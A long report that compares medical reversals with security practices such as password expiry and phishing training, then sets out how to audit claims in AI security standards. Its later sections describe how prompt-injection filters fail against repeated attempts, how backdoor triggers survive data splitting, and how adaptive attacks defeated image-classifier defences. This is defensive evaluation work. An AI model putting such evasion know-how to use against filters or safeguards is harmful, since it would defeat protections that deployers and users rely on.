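Software companies adopted agile methods on very weak evidence, and hospitals have often done the same with treatments. Doctors take up a treatment because the reasoning behind it is plausible or early studies look good, and a large trial follows only years later. When such a trial shows that an established practice does not work or does harm, researchers call the finding a *reversal*.

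Reversals of written advice can be defined more narrowly. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counts a reversal only if a society's newest guideline recommends against something its earlier guideline recommended and does not replace it with a new test or treatment. The second condition excludes treatments that worked but were replaced by better ones.

### Counts of reversals

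Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice already in use. In 146 of these (40.2%), the established practice was no better than a lesser or older one. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

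Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to the *Lancet* and *JAMA* from 2003 to 2017 and continued the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They counted only randomised trials and found 3,017 that tested a medical practice. They classed a practice as established if they found it in a guideline or could show that doctors used it outside trials. Of these trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and 415 of those had negative results. They then looked for a systematic review of each practice and dropped 19 cases that a review contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

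A similar count for cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology*, found 64. The percentages differ widely, partly because of the choice of denominator:

| Count | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of all tests, new practices included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 articles | 146 | 40% | 11% |
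| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 trials | 396 | 24% | 13% |
| Oncology journals | 495 trials | 64 | 13% | 4% |

Some of the 396 reversals are not firmly established. Systematic reviews confirmed 209, were inconclusive for 109, and did not exist for 78. One trial on the list offered women yearly breast screening from about the age of 40. The relative risk of dying of breast cancer was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the screening could have prevented a third of those deaths or none. A GRADE panel would call that result imprecise, not proof that screening at that age fails. Another entry, on a sleeping pill, rests on 16 people who took the pill and 12 who took a placebo. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail concern the same heart operation, so the list counts trials rather than separate practices. They acknowledge that other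 researchers might classify some cases differently.

### Why 40% of tests is not 40% of practices

The 40% figure in the 2013 count is a share of the 363 articles that tested an established medical practice, and those practices were not a random sample of everything doctors do. Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) nevertheless reported that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective.

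In a hypothetical set of 1,000 practices in routine use, 100 do not work. Researchers test 50, mostly ones that already look doubtful, and 20 fail. The 40% failure rate among tested practices is four times the 10% rate among all practices. Leading journals may widen the gap because their editors like surprising results.

The 40% figure could also be too low, because some ineffective practices may never be tested. A company that already sells a treatment has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it doesn't work. Industry was the sole funder of only 9.1% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered on the American site ClinicalTrials.gov from 2006 to 2014. The true share of ineffective practices could therefore be lower or higher than 40%, but the counts support the more modest conclusion that accepted practices fail well-run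 tests often enough to make acceptance alone poor evidence that a practice works.

### Heart-rhythm drugs: the wrong outcome

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave such patients the drugs encainide or flecainide to suppress the extra beats. They assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The extra beats were a surrogate outcome that was easy to measure with a portable recorder.

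The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption. The investigators first gave patients a drug openly and continued only with those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the treatment had "worked" by the usual measure for everyone in the main comparison. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to one of the two drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

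The earlier studies correctly showed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. More studies of the same kind, however large, would have raised confidence in the drugs without revealing the deaths. A filter's flag rate, one of the example metrics in the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines, is a surrogate measure, as the suppression of extra heartbeats was.

### Hormone therapy: different women, then different ages

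By the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones after menopause to protect women's hearts as well as to relieve hot flushes. The support for protecting the heart came from observational research. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 American women for up to ten years, those taking oestrogen had a relative risk of major heart disease of 0.56. But women who took hormones tended to be healthier, wealthier and more attentive to medical advice. Under GRADE, this evidence would start with a low rating. A relative risk below 0.5 could raise that rating, but 0.56 is slightly too high.

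The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran a randomised trial of oestrogen plus a second hormone, progestin. It enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, and the organisers stopped it early, in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 |
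| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 |

For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the hormones led to about seven more cases of heart disease, eight more cases of breast cancer and five fewer hip fractures. A later overview of the programme's trials, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues include among their reversals, concluded that hormone therapy is not suitable for preventing chronic disease.

The trial and the earlier studies differed in the women's ages as well as in confounding. Women in the trial were 63 on average, whereas most hormone users in the observational studies had started near menopause. In 2007, the investigators pooled this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and divided the women by time since menopause. The hazard ratio for heart disease (the relative rate at which cases occurred) was 0.76 for women within ten years of menopause, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.16, and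 1.28 for those 20 or more years past it, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.58. The result for the younger group is compatible with a benefit, no effect or a small harm, so it does not restore the old claim that hormones protect the heart. It does suggest that the 2002 findings overstated the danger for a woman of 51 who wants relief from hot flushes.

American drug labels have only recently changed to match this view. Boxed warnings, the most severe kind the FDA uses, date from 2003 (Dopico, 2026, *The HRT Boomerang*). On 30 October 2026, the FDA approved new labels for three more oestrogen patches (EconoTimes, 2026, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*). The new boxes no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or probable dementia, although warnings about the first two remain elsewhere on the label. Writing for the Israeli news site ynet, רייס (2026,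 *ההתנפלות על מדבקות לגיל המעבר*) reported that the FDA made the decision without an advisory committee and without presenting evidence. Updated guidelines highlight both hormones and non-hormonal treatments for symptoms such as hot flushes and night sweats (Ungar, 2026, *There’s New Guidance On Menopause Symptoms*). The new labels may well be right, but if the agency does not publish its reasoning, doctors cannot tell how much weight it gave to the age analysis or what new finding would change its mind again.

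### Peanuts: advice without a study

In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until age three. The advice was based on expert opinion and seemed prudent because a child who never eats peanuts cannot react to them. Nobody had run a trial to test whether avoiding peanuts prevented the allergy.

The first strong hint that avoiding peanuts in infancy did not prevent peanut allergy came from a comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel. In Britain, where parents avoided giving peanuts to infants, 1.85% of the children had the allergy. In Israel, where infants commonly eat peanut snacks, 0.17% did. In 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice to avoid peanuts for lack of evidence, but did not yet recommend giving them to infants.

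The LEAP trial, published in 2015, showed that feeding peanut to high-risk infants from an early age reduced their rate of peanut allergy. Researchers in London enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, but no strong reaction to peanut on a skin test. Half the families had to avoid peanut until the child was five, and the other half had to feed the child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. At age five, 54 of 314 children in the avoidance group were allergic to peanut (17.2%), compared with 10 of 314 in the eating group (3.2%). American guidelines changed in 2017 to recommend early peanut for such infants.

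The cautious advice stood for eight years, and in that time it may have caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. Security standards contain many precautions that nobody has tested because they seem to have no downside.

### Which recommendations last

The three cases involve different weaknesses, but because all are famous failures, they cannot show whether better evidence makes advice last longer. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) studied that question in American cardiology. Four reviewers extracted every class I recommendation, meaning that doctors should give the treatment, from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007, then looked for each one in the guideline's next edition.

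Of 619 recommendations, 495 were kept, 57 were downgraded or reversed, and 67 were dropped, according to Internal Medicine World Report. Among those backed by several randomised trials, NEJM Journal Watch reports that 3.8% were downgraded or reversed and 5.7% were dropped, so about 90% were kept. *Opinion based guideline recommendations less likely to stand the test of time* (Shore and Bradley, 2014) reports that, compared with this group, the odds of being dropped, downgraded or reversed were 3.14 times as high for recommendations based on opinion (confidence interval 1.69 to 5.85) and 3.49 times as high for those based on one trial or observational data (1.45 to 8.40). The intervals overlap too much to rank these two groups, but both did clearly worse than recommendations backed by several trials.

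This result fits the idea behind evidence grading better than Gartlehner and colleagues' result does, since they found that grades barely predicted which estimates would hold up. However, Neuman and colleagues measured whether committees kept their recommendations, not whether the recommendations were correct. Committee members can see the level of evidence beside each recommendation and may drop the weakly supported ones more readily. A recommendation based on opinion can also survive for decades if nobody tests it.

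Many cardiology recommendations still rest on expert opinion. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review of 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that 46.0% of recommendations rested on expert opinion and only 14.1% had the highest level of evidence.

### After a reversal

Herrera-Perez and colleagues observe that practitioners abandon a reversed treatment slowly and with resistance. Padded hip protectors, which doctors prescribed to prevent fractures in frail old people, stayed in regular use while repeated trials gave mixed results. Regulators also take time. The FDA approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under a fast-track scheme, and later research found that it did not lengthen patients' lives. The agency withdrew the approval in November 2011, when treatment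 cost $88,000 a year per patient.

Hormone therapy is a partial exception. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004) estimated that American prescriptions fell by more than a third in the year after the 2002 results. Patients saw the alarming headlines themselves and could stop taking the pills, whereas employees can't opt out of a company rule that makes them change their passwords every 60 days.

### Forced password changes

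Many organisations require staff to change their passwords every few months, and for decades official advice supported the practice. In 1985 a federal standard from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) limited passwords to a maximum life of one year. This was sound reasoning at the time, because an attacker with a slow computer might need months to guess a password, and by then it would have changed. A change would also lock out an intruder who had stolen a password without anyone noticing.

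In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) reported what they believed was the first measurement of whether expiry keeps such an intruder out. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They recovered 31,075 of the passwords and studied the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered at least one password that the user later replaced.

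The attack starts from the old password and applies small changes of the kind people make, such as raising a digit by one, swapping "a" for "@" or moving a block of characters to the front. An attacker wants to try the most likely changes first, so the researchers' program learned an order from four-fifths of the accounts. They tested that order on the rest and repeated the process until every account had been tested.

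The program found a later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average, when it had unlimited guesses, as an attacker with a copy of an encrypted file would. Against a login page that allows only a few tries, it broke into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Users who had made such small changes before tended to do so again, and with unlimited guesses the program found a later password for 63% of their accounts.

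The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not recover, and those passwords were probably stronger. Even if all of those accounts had resisted the attack, the 41% would fall only to about 31%. Still, expiry did stop this attack on more than half of the accounts studied. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without expiry, so they could not measure whether expiry also led people to choose weaker passwords. Their study shows that expiry often fails to serve its main purpose, but showing that organisations would be safer without it also requires evidence about the harm it does. In its FAQ, NIST gave two reasons for dropping the advice: people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, and the new password often resembles the old one.

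NIST first said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of SP 800-63B, prohibits the practice: organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". They must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The rule has no citation beside it, so readers who doubt it must find the research elsewhere.

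The prohibition came 15 years after the study, and many organisations were slower than NIST. In 2016, Lorrie Cranor asked staff at the US Federal Trade Commission why the agency was recommending frequent password changes to the public. They told her that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days (Slashdot, *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*). In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on NIST's draft, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. He asked NIST to say plainly that passwords shall not expire, but the final text does not include such a sentence.

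### Phishing training

In phishing, an attacker sends an email that tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly, and selling them is a multi-billion-dollar industry.

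In early laboratory studies, volunteers trained to spot fake emails got better at it. In some early workplace studies, fewer people clicked on fake emails as the months went by, but those studies had no untrained control group, so clicks may have fallen because the later emails were less convincing.

Lain and colleagues ran a 15-month experiment with about 14,000 employees of a large organisation and showed half of them an anti-phishing lesson that a specialist company had designed according to accepted guidelines. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that 801 people in the trained half clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

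*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, ran in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Four groups each received a different lesson after clicking on a fake phishing email. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about that email. The fifth group saw only an error message. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months, and the order of the emails varied so that an easy or difficult one could not distort the comparison.

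On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.905, confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), but the choice of email affected click rates far more. An email about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

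Few employees paid much attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. By contrast, volunteers in one of the earlier laboratory studies had spent 15 minutes on the training. In GRADE's terms, the laboratory evidence was indirect because it showed how training affects people who take it seriously, which most employees do not.

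People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a bad link later than those who received one but did not finish it. Getting more people to finish might therefore help, or conscientious people might just be more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues lean towards a real benefit, because finishing a static lesson brought no such improvement, but leave the question open. They also compared employees by how recently they had taken the yearly security course and found no significant difference in clicking. That comparison was not randomised, and everyone had to take the course.

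Whether phishing training counts as a reversal depends on whether it needs to have any effect at all or an effect large enough to matter. The San Diego trial did find an effect, a reduction in clicks of 1.7 percentage points. In a company with 10,000 employees, if 1,000 would click on an email without training, that reduction leaves 830 clicks, and an attacker may need only one. The trial covered a single organisation, measured clicks instead of stolen passwords or breaches, and did not test whether trained staff report suspicious emails sooner. Faster reporting could be a reason to keep the exercises.

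### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Much of the medical experience carries over to security. Clicks on fake emails are a surrogate outcome, as extra heartbeats were, and workplace studies without a control group are as open to confounding as the early research on hormones. Researchers can also randomise whole organisations. One of the 396 reversals comes from a trial in 20 intensive care units, half of which required staff to wear gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient. The requirement made no clear difference to the spread of two resistant bacteria. It closely resembles a security control because it is a routine that looks sensible and takes staff time every day.

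Unlike patients, attackers adapt to defeat what is used against them, so a well-run test of a filter may be out of date once attackers have studied the filter. A well-run trial of a blood-pressure drug from 1995 is still good evidence about that drug. The nearest medical parallel is a microbe that evolves resistance, as the virus behind covid-19 did to the antibody drugs. But evolution is undirected, whereas an attacker can read the standard, buy the recommended filter and practise against it in private.

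The heart-rhythm drugs were as dangerous in 1985 as in 1991, and CAST only revealed the danger. But security advice that was once right can become wrong as attackers and technology change. Forced password changes, for example, made more sense when guessing a password took months. A security standard therefore needs to record the attackers and technology each recommendation assumes, as well as the studies behind it.

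A high average success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try again. A vaccine that prevents 95% of cases is excellent. But if a filter stops 95% of prompt injections, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real chance may be higher, because the attacker can learn from each failure.

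Unlike doctors, security researchers can copy a system exactly, attack it with and without the control, and repeat the test in an afternoon without harming anyone. CAST's investigators had to wait for patients to die before they could compare outcomes. If a supplier claims that its filter stops every prompt injection, one reproducible attack that gets past it refutes the claim.

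## Turning a recommended control into a claim that can be checked

The claim that a filter stops every prompt injection is easy to test because one successful injection would disprove it. Few sentences in AI security standards are that clear. Before looking for evidence, an auditor has to find the sentences that say or imply that a control works and restate them precisely enough for a study to support or contradict them.

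### Finding and sorting the claims

The auditor first saves a dated copy of the text. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says that every page of the Exchange has an edit link at the top, so a sentence that an auditor criticises may be gone a month later.

The auditor then marks every sentence that states or implies that a control works. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement about a system that people can evaluate as true or false and support with objective evidence. Three questions, asked in this order, sort the sentences:

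1. Does the sentence state or imply that, because of a control, attacks will fail more often, do less harm or come to light sooner? If so, it is a claim of effect.
2. If not, does it tell somebody to keep a record, assign a role or follow a procedure? If so, it is a duty.
3. If not, it is a definition or background.

Only claims of effect need effectiveness evidence, and implementation evidence is enough for a duty. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, the chapter on attacks during development, contains claims of effect, duties and definitions. The statement "Filtering anomalous training samples can reduce the probability of successful data poisoning" is a claim of effect. The advice to record the origin and version of each model and dataset is a duty. The explanation that ensemble learning combines several learning algorithms for better predictions is a definition.

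Some entries combine a duty with a claim of effect and need to be split. In the entry on security programmes in OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, the duty is to have a programme that covers AI, and the claim is the stated objective, "Ensures adequate mitigation of AI security risks". An auditor who files the whole entry under duties will never check whether organisations with such a programme suffer fewer successful attacks.

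### Checking that two people find the same claims

Security advice is hard to sort into categories. *Security Best Practices* (2022) describes a project to sort 1,013 pieces of advice on securing internet-connected devices. The researchers began by assigning items directly to one of six categories, but agreed on only 30–40% of the items. They then switched to a tree of yes-or-no questions.

Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022), in *A Close Look at a Systematic Method for Analyzing Sets of Security Advice*, had a second person sort the same items with the tree. The two people agreed on only about 80% of individual items, even though the first judged 32% of the items actionable and the second judged 33% actionable. They differed most on advice that states a goal without a method, such as "data is secured in transit". One person put 10% of the items in that category and the other put 25%.

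Two people should therefore extract the claims separately and then compare their lists. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this illustrative example, two readers have gone through the same 200 sentences:

| | Reader B: claim of effect | Reader B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
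| Reader A: claim of effect | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Reader A: something else | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The readers agreed on 170 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.85. Reader A marked 30% of sentences as claims and reader B marked 25%. If they had marked sentences at random at those rates, both would have said "claim" for 7.5% of sentences (0.30 × 0.25) and "something else" for 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

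Raw agreement can be misleading when claims are rare. If each reader had marked 10 of the 200 sentences and only one sentence had been on both lists, they would still have agreed on 182 sentences, or 91%, but kappa would have been about 0.05. By the same formula, the 80% agreement that Barrera and colleagues found corresponds to a kappa of between 0.5 and 0.6.

The readers in the example then discuss the 30 sentences they disagree on, and keep their original lists so that others can see what changed. If kappa is low, they rewrite the sorting questions and try again on new pages. Nearly all the disagreements in the device study arose at five questions of the tree, so it helps to find the question where the readers first gave different answers.

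One person sorting the same text twice is a weaker check. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* (Alabdulatif, 2026) audited claims about encryption keys derived from biological material such as DNA. It reported a kappa of 0.83 between two rounds of verdicts on ten papers' main claims, both by the same person. The figure therefore shows that this person was consistent, not that a second expert would agree.

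Language models can speed up extraction, but they need similar checks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) used language-model agents to extract claims in two passes, and people reconciled the results. Readers can compare every extracted claim with the original sources, though they cannot rerun the extraction. The people reconciling the results won't see a claim that both passes missed, so somebody should also read a sample of pages without seeing the extracted claims.

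### Choosing which claims to audit first

A standard with hundreds of controls contains more claims than most auditors can investigate. They can rate each claim high, medium or low on three criteria and start with those rated high on at least two.

*Harm if the claim is false* depends on what organisations would do if they believed it. A company that believes a downloaded model is free of backdoors may let the model approve payments. A false claim about a quick, redundant check may waste only an afternoon.

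*Reliance* is how many people act on the claim and how much choice they have about doing so. It is higher when the claim supports a "shall" requirement, appears in contracts or passes into other documents. For example, the exam body EXIN hosts a copy of the OWASP AI Exchange (2026), which also feeds into international and European standards. Exam candidates and regulators can therefore end up reading a sentence written by a volunteer.

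*Signs of dispute* include a published attack that defeats the control and documents that contradict each other. For example, two OWASP projects differ on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists it among techniques to minimise the impact of manipulated data, while the AI Exchange warns that federated learning gives attackers more places to poison a model. The GenAI project has since published a new edition of its list, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), so an auditor should check whether it still includes the advice before spending time on it.

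A document can also contradict itself. According to the AI Exchange, checking the digital signatures on suppliers' components "prevents the introduction of malicious components into the system". But its entry on supply chains lists compromised suppliers as a limitation. An attacker who controls a supplier may be able to give a malicious model a valid signature.

Incident records help in judging harm, but they are incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents were relatively few. There may have been few successful attacks, or victims may not have noticed or reported them. In a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and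 the incident data agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act. Claims about limiting what agents can do are therefore good ones to audit early.

Claims about POISON ROBUST MODEL, the entry on further training and pruning, also belong near the top, because users may rely on these methods to clean models they cannot inspect. The auditor should add some claims picked at random from the rest of the standard. Disputed claims are more likely to fail, as with the medical practices that researchers chose to test, so their failure rate can't be applied to the whole standard.

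### The six-part question

The auditor rewrites each chosen claim as a question with six parts:

- **System:** the kind of model and how people use it.
- **Control:** the exact method and its settings.
- **Comparison:** what the organisation would do without the control.
- **Attacker:** what the attacker wants, knows and can do.
- **Outcome:** what testers measure, and how large a change matters.
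- **Time span:** how long the effect has to last.

Four of these parts correspond to GRADE's population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In security, the attacker has to be a separate part because the same control can stop a novice but fail against someone who has studied it.

The time span is necessary because a prediction without a deadline cannot be refuted, as Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't disprove the claim that somebody will guess it, because that could still happen tomorrow.

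Three entries in the AI Exchange leave a lot for the reader to fill in. DATA QUALITY CONTROL recommends finding and removing suspicious training examples. TRAIN DATA DISTORTION recommends smoothing untrusted training data or adding noise to it, to keep a model from learning an attacker's trigger. MODEL ENSEMBLE recommends splitting the training data at random, training a model on each part and ignoring any model whose output differs from the others'.

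| Part | DATA QUALITY CONTROL | TRAIN DATA DISTORTION | MODEL ENSEMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Any model not yet trained | Any model not yet trained | Not stated |
| Control | Several detection methods; users set the thresholds | Noise, smoothing or image compression; users find the amount by experiment | Random split; number of models not stated |
| Comparison | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
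| Attacker | Skilled attackers can make poisoned data look normal | No effect on attackers who can reach the data after distortion | Less effective the more samples the attacker poisons |
| Outcome | Lower probability of successful poisoning; no amount | Triggers stop working; no measure | Detection of poisoning; no measure |
| Time span | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The entry for DATA QUALITY CONTROL warns that filters may delete rare but valid examples and miss poisoned ones, and suggests testing them on datasets with known poison. The entry for TRAIN DATA DISTORTION includes an even more useful warning that experiments will not be conclusive, because a real attacker may find cleverer methods than the testers did. But its examples include methods that do not distort training data. One of them, STRIP, examines inputs to a finished model, so a favourable study of STRIP would not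 show that adding noise to training data works.

MODEL ENSEMBLE's single line on effectiveness leaves out an important weakness. Suppose an attacker plants 100 poisoned examples and the developer splits the data among five models. Each model receives about 20 of them. If 20 are enough to teach a model the trigger, all five will respond to it in the same way, so none will stand out.

A six-part question for DATA QUALITY CONTROL could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

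> A company trains an image classifier on pictures from the public web. An attacker who knows how the company filters its data can alter up to 1% of the pictures. Does deleting the pictures that activation clustering flags lower the attack success rate by at least 20 percentage points, compared with checking only file formats and labels? Does it still do so against attacks published over the next 12 months?

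Activation clustering groups training examples by the activity they produce inside the model, because poisoned examples may form their own group. The entry lists four other ways to find suspicious examples, and each needs its own question.

An auditor who turns a claim into a checkable question chooses most of the question's details, so the answer may not apply to the original claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that states "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of a named policy. Evidence for this narrower claim would not prove the firm's statement. The auditor should therefore keep the original wording beside the question and mark which parts came from the standard.

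Standards can supply more of these details themselves. The RATE LIMIT entry in OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* gives an example in which an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query a minute. It also states that rate limits do not affect attacks that work on the first try, and that attackers may use several accounts. Because the entry gives numbers, a reader can calculate that the same attack would take 100 minutes with 100 accounts, each limited to one query a minute.

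### Why the verb matters

A claim that a control "removes", "prevents" or "ensures" something covers every case within its scope, so one valid counterexample refutes it. A counterexample is valid only if the test used the control as described and the attacker had no more access than the claim allows. Failed attacks do not prove the claim, however many there are, because the next one may succeed.

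Even a mathematical proof of security holds only if its assumptions are true. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, lets information flow through its storage only as its security policy permits. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, reports that five years later the processor flaw Spectre violated the proved property. The proof had relied on assumptions about hardware that real processors did not meet. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples like this one. When a standard says that a control "prevents" attacks and that claim fails, the standards body can often keep a narrower claim that names the attacks the control still covers.

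A claim that a control "reduces" successful attacks is about the average, so one successful attack does not refute it. The claim needs an estimate of how large the reduction is. A filter that stops only three attacks in every 100 reduces successful attacks, but few banks would pay for it. The outcome in the six-part question therefore includes a minimum change.

Comparing organisations with and without a control may not settle whether it reduces attacks. Herley gives three reasons why a control that works may make no visible difference. Attackers may have had an easier way in, the attack may be too rare to measure, or the control may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the control should make a difference. Testers can often create those conditions by attacking a copy of the system.

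Claims that a control "can reduce" a risk or "may help" are almost impossible to refute, because a single success makes them true. Adding a number helps little if the conditions are vague. For example, the AI Exchange's entry on monitoring states that automatic responses "can reduce impact severity to zero when attacks are detected with sufficient confidence". If an attack does cause damage, someone defending the claim can always reply that confidence was not sufficient. The auditor should test the claim that would justify paying for the control, which is usually that it reduces harm by a worthwhile amount.

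No observation can refute a claim that a control is necessary. The 2025 poisoning entry calls versioning "crucial for maintaining model integrity". To refute this, somebody would have to show that a model without versioning will never be compromised. Herley argues that standards accumulate controls because a new attack is a reason to add one, but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. NIST did eventually drop forced password changes from its guidelines, but only after researchers had tested a narrower claim about locking out intruders. Calling a control a "best practice" makes no claim at all, in Herley's view, so the auditor should treat the phrase as an implied "reduces" claim.

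### The audit record

Each claim gets its own record. The auditor completes the first two stages before reading any studies, so that the results cannot influence the question. Zhao likewise requires the rule for deciding a claim to be set before any verdict. If a claim's wording is too vague to yield a question, the auditor should record that and not mark the claim as false. Alabdulatif uses separate verdicts for claims that lack support and claims that nobody can assess.

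| Stage | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Document, version, clause and date of saved copy | |
| | Exact wording | |
| | Names of the two readers; how they settled any disagreement | |
| | Harm if false, reliance, signs of dispute (high, medium or low) | |
| Question | System | |
| | Control | |
| | Comparison | |
| | Attacker | |
| | Outcome and smallest change that matters | |
| | Time span | |
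| | Parts supplied by the auditor | |
| | Universal or average claim | |
| | Result that would refute it | |
| Studies | Search terms, places searched and date | |
| | Studies found, with the strengths and flaws of each | |
| Rating | Certainty of the evidence as a whole, with reasons | |
| | Verdict on the original wording | |
| Requirement | Recommended strength and wording | |
| | Date of next review, and events that would bring it forward | |

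## Judging a single study of an AI defence

The audit record has a field for each study's strengths and flaws. In studies of AI defences, the most damaging flaw is usually a weak attack. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 published prompt injections, build a filter that catches 990 of them, and report an attack success rate of 1%. That rate measures how well the filter recognises old attacks. An attacker whose message is blocked will keep rewording it until it gets through, and the version that works will probably not be among the 1,000.

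A *static* test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The same filter can pass one test and fail the other, because a static test measures the share of a sample that the filter stops, while an adaptive attacker needs to find only one message that the filter misses.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first learned this from adversarial examples, the altered images that make a classifier go wrong. By 2017 several teams were building detectors to reject such images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in place. When the attacker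 had full knowledge of each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the detectors caught 98.5% of hostile digit images from an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker targeted the detector and the classifier together, every attack succeeded, and the attacker had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the detector.

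Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Standard attacks on image classifiers change an image in small steps. At each step, a program calculates the *gradient*, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would alter the classifier's answer, and shifts the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. Seven of the nine defences disrupted the gradient, for example by changing the image at random, so the program got stuck. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by working around the disrupted gradients.

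They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three, although some of these figures are for the defence without the extra training its developers had combined with it. The two defences that did not rely on disrupted gradients kept 47% and 15% accuracy. Both used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

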